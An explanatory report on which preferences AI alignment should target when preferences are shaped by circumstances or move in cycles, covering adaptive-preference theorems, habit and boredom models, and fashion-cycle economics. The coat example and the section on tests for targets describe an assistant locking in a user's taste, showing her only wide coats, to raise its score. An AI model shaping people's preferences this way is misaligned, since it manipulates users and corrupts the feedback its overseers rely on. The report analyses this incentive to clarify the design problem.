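# Which preferences should AI align to when preferences are shaped by circumstances and move in cycles?

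## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Most of its methods represent what people want as preferences, which are rankings of some options above others. Developers collect choices, clicks or side-by-side comparisons of answers, fit a mathematical model to them, and train the system to produce whatever the model scores highest. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the data are people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach preference matching, under which a system counts as aligned with a person to the extent that it satisfies her preferences.

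The model usually contains one fixed ranking. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes two ways this happens. Developers may pick a set of values or preferences once and keep it as the target, or a personal assistant may infer what its user prefers at the moment and treat that as the target. This simplification does little harm when an assistant books one flight, but it starts to matter when a system serves the same person for months or years, because people's preferences change.

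Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant has to follow one instruction or the other. A designer who wrote down a single ranking of her preferences has already made that choice, probably without noticing, because the ranking depends on when the designer happened to collect the data. Moral judgements raise the same difficulty. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers aligning a system to people's latest moral preferences, their earlier ones or some combination, and adds that some changes of mind ought to count while others perhaps should not.

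### Three candidate targets

An alignment target is what designers build a system to serve. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Three targets similar to some of these matter most when preferences change.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. Choices are plentiful, a system can observe them as they happen, and economists have long worked with them. But they are a poor guide to what is good for someone. Gabriel points to addiction, missing information, and people who have come to expect little because they have had little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a click may neither benefit the person who clicks nor reflect her values. For example, someone might tap a headline at midnight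 and read for twenty minutes, even though she would say she would rather have slept.

Her answer in the morning would be closer to a reflective preference, one that a person holds, or would hold, after informed and careful thought. This resembles Gabriel's informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she were rational and had the facts. Nobody can simply observe a reflective preference. Someone has to decide how much information is enough and which errors to correct, and Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a ranking of options contains no guidance on either.

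An underlying value is a more general and lasting aim that particular preferences serve or express. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) explains that values are an appealing target because preferences depend on how people currently understand their options, while values are supposed to be what they really care about. Edelman and colleagues mention a person who asks an AI assistant about health and turns out to mean vitality and joy, where a cruder system would have optimised for a long life. A man with that value could read every study on diet, choose a strict regime after long thought, and then find that it drains his vitality. His reflective preference would be sincere and well informed but would not serve his value. Revealed preferences can also fail to reflect values, as when someone who cares about connection with friends spends the evening scrolling through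 their posts.

An underlying value, in the sense above, is a person's own aim and need not be a moral one. Gabriel uses "value" differently, for what an AI morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. A lasting value can still change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into four layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values. They describe the values as relatively persistent but cite evidence of change in every layer.

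### Preferences that circumstances help to make

An endogenous preference is one partly formed by the circumstances, choices or systems that people use it to judge. Suppose a commuter has driven to work for ten years because her city built roads but no railway. She now prefers driving, and a planner cites her preference as evidence that the roads were a good idea. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the roads helped form her preference.

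Standard economics avoids the problem by assuming that preferences are stable and come from outside the economy (Jacobs 2016, *Accounting for Changing Tastes*). Milton Friedman defended this as a division of labour, in which psychologists explain where wants come from and economists study their consequences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) thinks economists have clung to the assumption because they need a fixed standard for judging an economy. If preferences changed with the economy, he writes, using them to judge it would be like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

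AI systems can also shape preferences. A recommender that has picked someone's films for three years has probably influenced the taste she now uses to rate its picks. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this performative target shift, meaning that the system's actions change the preferences and values against which people later evaluate it.

### Three meanings of "cyclical"

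People call preferences cyclical for three different reasons, and the differences affect what an AI should do about them.

In this report, a preference cycle is a taste that goes away and comes back. Fashion is an obvious example. Northwestern University (2026) reported an analysis of roughly 37,000 images of women's clothing from 1869 onwards, in which styles rose, fell out of favour and returned about every 20 years. This pattern describes what a whole population wears, and doesn't establish that any one woman's taste follows the same cycle.

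A person's preferences are intransitive when she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all at the same time rather than in succession. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book on decision theory, gives the example of someone choosing how much sugar to have in her coffee. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there she prefers the sweeter coffee. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

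The money pump is the usual argument that such a ranking is irrational. In the book's version, a dean offers a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the extra prestige outweighs the $500 difference in pay. But she prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the prestige. Starting with the full professorship, she pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps: to the assistant post, then to the associate post, then back to the full professorship. She ends up with the contract she started with and $60 less.

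A candidate who foresees the whole sequence can avoid paying. She sees that taking the associate post will lead her to pay for the full professorship, so she keeps the assistant post. The book then gives a version in which foresight does not protect her. She starts with the full professorship, and the dean asks for a small payment to let her keep it without further offers. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She knows she would accept the assistant post at the last stage, so she would accept the associate post at the stage before. Her choice at the start is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship minus a small payment, and she pays. The argument remains in dispute. Jacobs reports two replies. One is that competition between traders would protect people with such rankings. The other is that people may rank three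 options differently once they see all of them together.

The argument assumes that the person's preferences stay the same from the first trade to the last, so it gives no reason to call someone irrational for liking wide coats one year and narrow ones the next.

A circular improvement path is a series of changes, each preferred when the person makes it, that ends where it began. von Weizsäcker constructs one from three bundles of goods and a person whose ranking depends on which bundle she is used to. Used to A, she ranks B first, A second and C last. Used to B, she ranks them C, B, A. Used to C, she ranks them A, C, B. None of these rankings contains a loop. Yet she moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and every move is an improvement by the ranking she holds at the time. Read the letters as a city flat, a suburban house and a village cottage, and the story is quite ordinary,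 apart from the removal bills. (von Weizsäcker goes on to prove theorems about when such circles cannot occur.)

When preferences move in cycles, the question of which ones an AI should serve concerns the returning taste and the circular improvement path. Intransitive preferences matter mainly because they are easy to confuse with these two. If someone swaps A for B, B for C and C for A, they may have one circular ranking that never changed, or three consistent rankings held one after another. Jacobs explains that choices alone cannot show which is true, because any test of whether preferences are consistent has to assume they are stable, and vice versa.

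### A coat for two years

An invented case shows how much the choice of target matters. A woman asks an AI assistant to buy her one coat, which will last two years. Her taste alternates each year between wide and narrow cuts, and this year she favours wide. Every year she rates a coat in the favoured cut 10, one in the other cut 2, and a plain coat 7. The assistant adds up each coat's ratings over the two years.

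| How the assistant scores the two years | Wide | Plain | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both years by this year's taste | 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Both years by next year's taste | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Each year by that year's taste | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Each year by that year's taste, with her taste kept on wide | 20 | 14 | 4 |

The assistant knows all her ratings and can easily add them up, but it can't identify the best coat until somebody picks a scoring rule. Scoring by this year's taste favours the wide coat, and scoring by next year's favours the narrow one. Scoring each year by that year's taste favours the plain coat, though she never ranks it first. That last result depends on the numbers, since a plain coat rated 5 each year would total 10 and lose to both the others. It also assumes that a 10 in a wide year means as much as a 10 in a narrow year, which nobody can tell from her purchases.

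The bottom row uses the same rule as the row above it, but the assistant can now hold her taste where it is, for example by showing her only pictures of wide coats. The wide coat then gets full marks, scoring 20 against the plain coat's 14, because the assistant has shaped her taste to suit it. Carroll and colleagues give formal counterparts to these rules. Their initial-reward objective scores everything by the preferences a person starts with, as the top row does, and their real-time-reward objective scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment.

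An economist might object that the woman's preferences never change, because she always wants whichever style she favours that year. Jacobs shows that almost any behaviour fits a stable ranking if the ranking includes enough conditions. Someone who wants winter boots in January and ice cream in July, for example, has one stable ranking if it takes account of the month. Including the coat buyer's current taste in her ranking does give her a single ranking, but only by adopting the rule that each year should be judged by its own taste. It also makes her taste one more condition that the assistant might adjust. Carroll and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their formal version of this approach, in which adding the person's state of mind to the description of the world leaves open whose evaluation should count.

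### Three tests for any target

Großmann divides the problem of specifying a target into a normative part (what the target should be), an epistemic part (what people want and what actions will lead to) and a dynamic part (the target changes over time). He concludes that alignment is not well defined. That conclusion is stronger than the coat example requires, and he accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Applying the same three tests to each target is more useful, because it shows where each one fails.

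One test of an alignment target is whether it gives an answer when a person's preferences cycle between two tastes. Serving this year's taste gives an answer, but it reverses if the person asks a year later. A target doesn't deal with the cycle if it gives no answer, or if its answer depends only on the date of the request.

Another test is whether the target rewards the AI for influencing preferences. An objective contains an influence incentive when the best-scoring behaviour includes changing people's preferences, as in the bottom row of the table. Influence can also mean preventing a change that would otherwise have happened, which is how the assistant scores best in the coat case. The result is called lock-in.

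The remaining test is whether anyone can learn the target from data. Behaviour underdetermines even stable preferences because, as Gabriel notes, any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. Cycles make the problem worse. Suppose the woman used to buy a new coat every year, always in the style she favoured that year, and the assistant has ten years of undated receipts. The standard model of noisy choice, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, assumes that people pick an option more often the higher they value it. Fitted to those receipts, it would score wide and narrow equally and put plain far below them, because she never bought a plain coat. But for a coat that has to last two years, plain does best on her own year-by-year ratings.

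## How circumstances form preferences, and when improvement goes in a circle

Two people can buy the same thing every week, one out of habit and the other after careful thought, and their receipts will look the same. How a preference formed affects what we can infer from it, so anyone deciding which preferences an AI should serve needs some idea of how preferences form.

### Habit and experience

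People often come to like what they have had plenty of. Von Weizsäcker notes that the Prussian kings had to press potatoes on their subjects, who later preferred them to other staples. In *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, Day (1986) cites evidence from the Canadian economy and from individual households that past consumption affects present demand. He adds that this evidence is poorly suited to showing whether tastes eventually settle.

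In a small model of Day's, two people with identical psychology can develop opposite tastes because one earns more. A consumer spends a share of her income on one good, and that share is proportional to how much of the good she consumed in the previous period. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the good costs 1 per unit, that each unit consumed adds two percentage points to the next period's share, and that she starts with 10 units. On an income of 60, she next spends 20 per cent of it, which buys 12 units, then 14.4, and so on until she buys nothing else. On an income of 40, the same 10 units lead to 8, then 6.4, and eventually almost none. A system that observed both people only late in the process would correctly infer that one loves the good and the other has no use for it, without detecting that income caused the difference.

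Experience can also change what people choose by teaching them something. A shopper who tries a new olive oil and buys it again may simply have learned that it is good. Jacobs explains that economists can then define her preferences over qualities such as flavour, rather than over bottles, and treat them as fixed. But he adds that people absorb much of their experience without noticing, so the shopper may be unable to tell whether she has learned something about the oil or has come to want something different. Asking her might not help, because someone who likes to think of herself as consistent has a motive to attribute a new taste to new circumstances.

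Merely owning something also affects how much people value it. In experiments that von Weizsäcker cites, people who happen to own a coffee mug value it more than people who don't.

### Questions, menus and other people

Sometimes a person has no ranking until somebody asks for one, and she constructs it while answering. Jacobs lists experiments in which people ranked two options one way when they chose between them and the opposite way when they priced each one. If they had held one ranking all along, both methods should have recovered it. Choices can also depend on what else is offered. Jacobs repeats Amartya Sen's example of a man who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines when the offer is tea or cocaine. The man declines because the second offer changes what he knows about his host, not because he finds tea less attractive.

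People are also much more likely to choose an option when it is the default. Von Weizsäcker sees this as another case of people favouring what they already have, and treats the default as something they already have. That seems strained for a pre-ticked box on a form, because nobody has had it long enough to get used to it.

*The Instability of Preferences* (Bronk and Beckert, 2022) argues that markets help construct preferences. People cannot rank a product that nobody has imagined yet, and buyers of a new product have to guess what owning it will be like, with help from marketing and shared ways of judging quality. Buyers also care about goals that have no common scale, such as efficiency and environmental protection. No trade-off between such goals is uniquely rational, so a striking event or a clever campaign for an "ethical" product can shift many people's trade-offs at once. Unlike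 random errors, these shared shifts do not average out across a population.

Copying others makes sense when they may know more. Jacobs describes models of herd behaviour in which people ignore their own private information and follow the crowd. These herds are fragile, since a little new information can start or stop one. Nobody's tastes need to change in such a model, because people are only revising what they believe about the options. By contrast, von Weizsäcker treats imitation as a real change in preferences, in which consumption feeds back into taste much as it does in habit, except that the consumption is other people's. (Fashion depends on this feedback and also on the wish to look different.)

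### Choosing an outlook

People sometimes set out to change what they care about, for instance by joining a church or by deciding to stop measuring themselves by their salary. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model this as the choice of a worldview, which shapes how a person judges her experiences. Write α for the worldview she has now, α′ for one she might adopt, and z(α′) for what she would do once she had adopted it. U(α, z) is how good the action z looks from worldview α. In the simplest version of the model she picks the α′ that scores highest on

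(1 − λ) U(α′, z(α′)) + λ U(α, z(α′))

The weight 1 − λ applies to her new life as judged by the standards she would then have, and λ applies to the same life as judged by her standards today. Bernheim and co-authors call the trait that sets this balance "mindset flexibility", and a more flexible person has a lower λ.

Suppose a solicitor has an ambitious outlook, under which long hours at her firm score 6 and a quiet job in the country scores 2. Under a contented outlook, the quiet job would score 9 and the firm 3. While she is ambitious, staying as she is scores 6. Taking the quiet job and becoming contented scores 9(1 − λ) + 2λ, where λ is the weight she gives her current outlook, so she changes if λ is below 3/7. A less flexible solicitor with the same options, whose λ is above 3/7, stays at the firm. Once the first solicitor is contented, her present life scores 9 and a return to ambition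 scores 6(1 − λ) + 3λ, which is never more than 6, so she does not go back.

In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. A naive chooser, meaning someone who expects to keep whichever outlook she picks next, cannot cycle among outlooks if each action has one outlook that rates it highest and recommends it. Her present action is already the best one by her present standards, so any new action must look worse to her now. A switch can therefore be worthwhile only if the new life, judged by its own standards, scores higher than the old life did by the old standards. Each switch raises her score, from 6 to 9 in the solicitor's case, and no later switch can lower it.

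The result assumes that a 9 from one outlook means more than a 6 from another, a comparison nobody could make from the coat buyer's purchases in the previous section. It also favours outlooks that produce high ratings easily. Bernheim and colleagues consider a case with two outlooks, one of which gives higher ratings throughout. A person who foresees her own later choices always ends up with that outlook, unless she gives no weight to her future standards. An inflexible person gets there through more intermediate steps. The ratings cannot show whether she is better off at the end or has only become less demanding.

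### A measuring rod that stretches in a known way

Preferences formed in these ways cause trouble for what von Weizsäcker calls normative individualism, the practice of judging an economy only by its members' own preferences. He compares using such preferences to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. Someone who knew how the rod's length varied with the table could still measure with it, so he looks for a rule that governs how preferences change. He considers only one influence on them, a person's own past consumption.

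In the theory, people choose between baskets, each a list of goods and their amounts. If someone consumes basket x for long enough, her preferences settle into the preferences induced by x, written ρ(x). In a simplified version, called the classroom model, they settle after one period, so yesterday's basket determines today's preferences.

A person's preferences are adaptive if, whenever she prefers y to x while used to x, she still prefers y to x once she is used to y. For example, if a Berliner with adaptive preferences would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after she moves there. Preferences that never change satisfy the definition trivially, so the theory includes standard economics as a special case. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) sees a close relation to what the philosopher Jon Elster also calls adaptive preferences, or "sour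 grapes", the habit of thinking less of things one cannot have. The definition covers both the move to Paris and cases like Elster's, in which adaptation can reconcile people to having very little.

When preferences adapt, someone used to one basket of goods, A, may prefer it to another, B, but prefer B once she is used to B. Asking her which is better can therefore produce two answers. Von Weizsäcker instead asks whether she could move from A to B through steps she would accept at the time, and whether she could also move back. He defines an improvement sequence as a series of baskets in which she prefers each basket to the previous one, according to the preferences that the previous one induced.

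His example with two goods can be illustrated with tea and coffee. Suppose a woman used to x₁ cups of tea and x₂ cups of coffee a week prefers a week of y₁ and y₂ cups whenever x₁/y₁ + x₂/y₂ is less than 2. She is used to four of each. She declines two teas and fifteen coffees, because 4/2 + 4/15 is about 2.27, but accepts three teas and seven coffees, which give about 1.90. Once she is used to that week, she accepts the two teas and fifteen coffees she turned down before, because 3/2 + 7/15 is about 1.97. After she gets used to those, her original four of each gives 4.25, so she would decline to go straight back.

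To judge whether the end of such a sequence is better than its beginning, von Weizsäcker adds what he calls the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people who could either stay where they are or follow an improvement sequence from there prefer the sequence, provided they expect that no such sequence will bring them back to where they began. They know their tastes will change along the way but may not know how. He considers this a weak assumption, and it is his only comparison of lives lived under different preferences. Others, including Gary Becker and Sen, have used meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, but von Weizsäcker thinks this only moves the fixed preferences up a level.

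### The two theorems

Theorem 1 shows that no improvement sequence returns to its starting basket if the person's preferences are adaptive, continuous, non-satiated and regular.

Continuity means that if she prefers y to x, a small enough change in either basket or in her preferences will not reverse this. Non-satiation means that she prefers a basket with more of every good. An indifference curve joins baskets she rates equally. With two goods, regularity means that the indifference curves through a basket before and after a change of taste either coincide or meet only at that basket. With more than two goods, a further condition is that if she can improve from x to z by way of y, she can also do so by way of some mixture of x and z.

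The full proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for the case in which satisfaction is cardinal, here meaning that one can compare amounts of it even between different preferences. Write U(x; q) for the satisfaction someone gets from basket x when she has preferences q. Assume that she gets the most from any basket when she is used to it, so that U(x; ρ(x)) is at least as great as U(x; q) for every other q. Then along an improvement sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on,

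U(x₀; ρ(x₀)) < U(x₁; ρ(x₀)) ≤ U(x₁; ρ(x₁)) < U(x₂; ρ(x₁)) ≤ U(x₂; ρ(x₂)) < …

Wherever the sign is <, she moves to a basket she prefers. Wherever it is ≤, she gets used to the basket she has, which by assumption cannot lower her satisfaction. Her satisfaction therefore rises over the whole sequence, so the last basket cannot be the first one. Like the solicitor's ladder, this argument requires comparing satisfaction across different standards. The longer proof avoids that comparison but requires continuity, non-satiation and regularity.

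Theorem 2 assumes that preferences are continuous and non-satiated, that no improvement sequence is circular, and that what a person eventually buys on a given budget does not depend on her initial tastes. Under these assumptions, there is a function V that ranks all baskets and stays the same while her preferences change. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. He calls V a quasi-utility function. It resembles the fixed utility function of standard economics, but it ranks baskets by whether she could get from one to another through steps she would accept, not by which one she prefers today.

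Her preferences are therefore adaptive. If she preferred y while used to x, and x while used to y, then going from x to y and back to x would be a circle, and the theorem assumes there are no circles.

For the tea and coffee drinker, V ranks each week by the cups of tea multiplied by the cups of coffee, which gives 16, then 21, then 30. When the two ratios in her rule add up to less than 2, their product must be less than 1, so multiplying the cups always gives a larger number for the new week than for the old one. Because this number rises at every step, it cannot return to its starting value.

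The designer of a long-serving AI assistant would like to have something like a fixed ranking underneath moving preferences. In principle, someone could also learn this ranking from data, because V governs long-run demand, which is what people buy once their tastes have adjusted to prices. If tea becomes four times as expensive relative to coffee, the drinker's ratio of tea to coffee falls to half its original level straight away, and eventually to a quarter as her taste for tea weakens. Purchases made in the first weeks would understate the long-run response, so anyone estimating V has to wait for tastes to settle after every price change.

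### Three consistent rankings that make a circle

Adaptive preferences alone do not rule out circles. In the three-basket example from the previous section, a woman moves from a city flat (A) to a suburban house (B), then to a village cottage (C), and then back to the flat.

| Used to | Ranking, best first | Swap she accepts | Same pair once she is used to the new home |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, A, C | A for B | B above A |
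| B | C, B, A | B for C | C above B |
| C | A, C, B | C for A | A above C |

The last column shows that after every move she still prefers her new home to the one she has just left, as the definition of adaptive preferences requires, but her moves form a circle.

The cardinal proof helps show what has gone wrong. If getting used to a home never lowered her satisfaction with it, her satisfaction would rise with each move, so it could not be back at its original level when she returned to the flat. At some point, then, getting used to a home must make her less satisfied with it, even though she still prefers it to the last one. Many people feel this way about a house after a year or two.

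Theorem 1 does not cover the example because it assumes goods that come in any quantity. Tea and coffee can be mixed in any proportion, and the theorem's assumptions of continuity and regularity restrict how tastes for the mixtures behave. The flat, the house and the cottage are separate options with no mixtures between them. The same is true of careers and of the options in most large decisions on which someone might want an AI's advice. The theorem therefore does not rule out circles in these choices, however adaptive a person's preferences are.

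*Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) states in its summary that improvement sequences are free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive, but omits the further assumptions. Von Weizsäcker's own example shows that without those assumptions, adaptive preferences don't rule out circles.

### Boredom

A shorter circle, with only two steps, appears when people tire of what they have. Day describes someone who can afford either a skiing trip or a beach holiday each year. If she gets a satisfaction of 3 from whichever she did not do last year and 2 from a repeat, she always prefers the one she did not just have. This violates the definition of adaptive preferences, because each option becomes less appealing once she has had it.

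Day then supposes that she knows all this about herself and plans her holidays years ahead. The best plan is still the same alternation. She makes no mistake, and she would never wish she had settled on one resort.

Von Weizsäcker calls preferences of this kind anti-adaptive, and they look much worse in his own illustration. A man sells his piano for €500. Without it, he comes to value a piano at more than €700, so he buys a similar one for €700. He saw each trade as an improvement, yet he ends up with the kind of piano he started with and €200 less. Von Weizsäcker argues that traders could make a living from such people, and he expects learning and evolution to have made such people rare.

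The two stories differ in what the person gets along the way. The holidaymaker enjoys every trip, and the change is part of what she is paying for. The piano owner pays €200 and ends up back where he started. Returning to an old preference therefore doesn't by itself show that someone has made a mistake, and an AI that treated every return as an error would sometimes interfere with changes that people enjoy.

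According to von Weizsäcker, theories of adaptive preferences can accommodate a liking for variety if economists measure preferences over a long enough period. Someone who switches between meat and fish from day to day may have stable preferences about a week's menu. This method works well for meals, but it is less useful for the woman from the previous section, whose taste in coats alternates each year. It gives her a stable preference for owning a wide coat and a narrow coat over two years. That may describe her accurately, but the assistant was asked to buy one coat, and the preference doesn't determine which. The method helps less as the cycle gets longer. For a style that returns after twenty years, economists would have to treat two decades of clothes as a single choice.

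Day goes further and rejects acyclic preferences outright, because the pursuit of variety is so common. In another of his models, a person's liking for a good rises with the amount she consumed last time until that amount reaches half of what her income could buy, and then falls. At low incomes, her consumption settles at a steady level. At higher incomes it can alternate, and with one choice of numbers she switches for ever between spending about 51 and 80 per cent of her income on the good. At still higher incomes, her consumption can become erratic and never repeat. Although nothing in the model is random, an observer with a few years of her receipts might take this for random noise.

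These models show that rational people could behave in cycles, but not how many do. The evidence for the opposite view, that preferences are adaptive, is no stronger. Von Weizsäcker supports it by pointing to habit formation, the success of education and even the success of Western society over several centuries. His favourite example is piano lessons, which parents would have no reason to insist on if learning to play made children dislike the piano. Habits and piano lessons do suggest that many preferences are adaptive, but others may not be, and a single person might well have both kinds.

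### What the theorems allow anyone to conclude

Published criticism has focused on the step from a person's improvements to a judgement about what is better for her. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a 2014 comment, Vanberg accepts that adaptive preferences capture something important about people, but he doubts the Improvement Axiom. He argues that it sounds plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for alcohol or tobacco, where each cigarette may be an improvement by the smoker's standards at the time. Day had already noticed this difficulty, writing that someone at risk of addiction has to put abstinence above anything she might later prefer, even though a subjectively improving sequence leads to drinking.

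Vanberg also objects that the axiom brings in a new kind of preference, because it has people choose between whole sequences of baskets, while the rest of the theory has them choose between baskets one period at a time. If people can choose between sequences, he asks, why should an economist want a single ranking of the baskets? The holidaymaker, for example, clearly prefers alternating between snow and sand to repeating either one, but has no lasting preference between the two.

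He also does not accept that stable institutions and predictable behaviour prove the theory. The argument shows at most that preferences are not anti-adaptive, which does not make them adaptive. A learning process that depended on how rewarding each choice turned out to be could also make people fairly predictable.

In his 2024 book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker expands the theory and argues that the experimental findings against fixed preferences are consistent with adaptive ones. This is weak support for the theory, because habits and the mug experiments fit several theories. The book also extends the idea to other people's influence, and one chapter treats imitation and advertising as cases of adaptive preferences. He still needs assumptions beyond adaptiveness to exclude circles, and he keeps the Improvement Axiom. For tastes that adjust gradually, he obtains the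 result for "smoothly adaptive" preferences, under which a person's satisfaction with an unchanging basket never falls while she gets used to it.

The requirement that a person's long-run demand not depend on her initial tastes is also hard to meet. It holds in the two-good example because past consumption has only a moderate effect on taste. If the effect were strong enough, a slight initial lean towards tea or coffee would grow until she drank almost none of the other. She would then have no single long-run demand from which to work out V. Von Weizsäcker concedes that in such cases a person will very likely settle on a basket that is better than similar baskets but not the best overall, and he leaves this case for a more complete theory.

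Even when every assumption holds, V may rank options differently from the person it describes. It ranks the fifteen-coffee week above four cups of each, but a drinker used to four of each would refuse to switch. An economist who took V to be her true interest could recommend making her switch anyway, as a parent makes a child practise the piano. Vanberg thinks this would betray the individual liberty that the theory is meant to protect. Moving her gradually would avoid force, but she would have agreed to each step without ever agreeing to the overall change. The theorems establish that such a series of steps exists, but not that anyone has the right to lead her through it.

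Elsewhere von Weizsäcker compares a choice to a ballot, which counts regardless of the voter's reasons. Vanberg replies that if this is the principle, people should be free to choose, and it doesn't matter whether their preferences are adaptive or whether a single correct ranking exists.

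## How fashion cycles arise, and what stays fixed in them

The circles in the previous section involved one person at a time, who got used to things or grew tired of them. Fashion cycles depend on what other people do. A woman who stopped wearing narrow coats last year may have done so because too many or too few other people had started wearing them, rather than because she was bored with them.

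The sociologist Georg Simmel argued in 1904 that people follow fashions partly to belong and partly to stand apart, and he connected both motives with class. In a passage that Coelho, Klein and McClure quote in *Fashion Cycles in Economics* (2004), he wrote that the upper classes drop a fashion as soon as the lower classes prepare to take it up. He also mentioned a simple desire for change as a motive.

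Neither the desire to belong nor the desire to stand apart produces a fashion cycle by itself. People who only wanted to belong would settle on one style and keep it, while people who only wanted to stand apart would spread evenly across the available styles. Economists have combined the two motives in several ways, and their models differ in what stays the same in a person while the fashion changes.

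### Two colours and two kinds of people

In a model from 1992, the economist Kiminori Matsuyama gave each motive to a different kind of person. Everyone wears either blue or red, and people meet in pairs at random. Conformists want to match the people they meet, while nonconformists want to differ from them. Now and then a person reconsiders and picks the colour that suits her better, given what everyone is wearing at that moment. Only a few people reconsider at once, so the share wearing each colour changes gradually.

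Two numbers describe the population. The share of conformists is θ, and β measures how strongly meetings are biased towards the other type. At β = 0.5 there is no bias. At β = 0.8, a person is four times as likely to meet any given member of the other type as any given member of her own. Two ratios follow from these numbers:

m = β(1 − θ) / ((1 − β)θ)

m* = βθ / ((1 − β)(1 − θ))

The ratio m is the number of nonconformists a conformist meets for every conformist she meets, and m* is the number of conformists a nonconformist meets for every nonconformist she meets. The colours cycle for ever if m* > m > 1, which is equivalent to β > θ > 1/2.

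| θ | β | m | m* | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 36 | A lasting custom |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.67 | 6 | A lasting cycle |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 6 | 2.67 | An even split |

When θ is 0.9, a conformist meets nine conformists for every four nonconformists. Once all the conformists wear blue, each of them meets mostly people in blue, even if every nonconformist wears red. Nobody then has a reason to change. Red could have become the custom instead if more people had worn it at the start.

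When θ is 0.6, a conformist meets eight nonconformists for every three conformists. If the conformists wore blue and the nonconformists red, she would mostly see red, so she would switch to red. As red spread among the conformists, the nonconformists would switch to blue, and the conformists would follow them again.

The chase dies out when θ is 0.4 because nonconformists then meet their own kind more often than conformists do. A conformist who moves to blue makes it more attractive to other conformists, which keeps the swings going, while a nonconformist who does so makes it less attractive to other nonconformists, which damps them. When θ is 0.6, 27 per cent of conformists' meetings are with other conformists, and only 14 per cent of nonconformists' meetings are with other nonconformists, so the swings continue. When θ is 0.4, the percentages are reversed, and each group ends up half in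 blue and half in red.

The lasting cycle at θ = 0.6 and β = 0.8 has four turning points, which follow from the rules above.

| Conformists in blue | Nonconformists in blue | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 61% | Nonconformists start moving to red |
| 61% | 46% | Conformists start moving to red |
| 52% | 39% | Nonconformists start moving to blue |
| 39% | 54% | Conformists start moving to blue |

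The share of conformists in blue therefore swings between about 39 and 61 per cent. Nonconformists turn towards each colour first, which is why Corneo and Jeanne (1994), in *A Theory of Fashion Based on Segmented Communication*, call them fashion leaders and the conformists followers. Because the two groups peak at different times, the share of the whole population in blue moves only between 45 and 55 per cent. Someone who saw only total sales figures might not notice the cycle.

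People can satisfy their preferences each time they switch without becoming any more satisfied overall. A conformist who reconsiders at the right moment can match 58 per cent of the people she meets rather than 42 per cent. But other people keep switching too, and at every point in the cycle conformists as a group match in about half their meetings and nonconformists differ in about half of theirs, as they would if everyone chose at random. Under the lasting custom at θ = 0.9, conformists match in 69 per cent of their meetings and nonconformists differ in 97 per cent of theirs.

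Cycles also require a bias towards meeting the other type, whatever the value of θ, but in ordinary life people mostly mix with people like themselves. The model is more plausible if "meeting" includes watching someone from a distance, since a conformist may pay more attention to a singer she has never met than to her neighbours.

### Neighbours and personal style

In *Hipsters and the Cool* (Golman, Bugbee and colleagues, 2020), each person wants both to fit in with her neighbours in a social network and to be unique among them, which is closer to Simmel's view. Choices would settle down if people mixed at random across the whole population, but when people respond only to their neighbours, choices typically drift at random or move in irregular cycles. In this model, a style that is gaining followers also tends to keep gaining them for a while.

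People may also like some styles better than others, whatever the crowd is doing. In *Chunky Shoes* (2013), people range from strong nonconformists, who want a style few others wear, to strong conformists, who want a popular one. Whenever somebody invents a new style, a trend follows: nonconformists adopt the style first, then the "wanna be's" as it becomes more common, and finally the conformists. Cycles become possible when people have personal likings as well. For example, a nonconformist who has always liked wide coats, but gave them up when everyone bought one, might go back to them once everyone else has stopped wearing them.

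### Fashion as a way of choosing company

Simmel's upper classes cared about who copied them, and in several models people care more about who shares their style than about how many do. *Fixed Preferences and Changing Tastes* (Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, 1990) presents one such model, in which the population is divided into classes and new generations make their choices while older ones are still around. What people want from a product depends on who else uses it. That dependence never changes, but the product they choose can. Corneo and Jeanne attribute the cycle to equilibrium selection. The same fixed preferences can support more than one self-sustaining pattern of behaviour, and demand cycles in some of these patterns.

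Corneo and Jeanne build a model around cafés in a tourist town. Both natives and tourists prefer a café where a high proportion of the customers are natives. Everyone knows the old café. A new one opens that costs more to visit, and at first only a few people know where it is. They tell the people they meet, and natives mostly meet other natives, so word spreads faster among natives.

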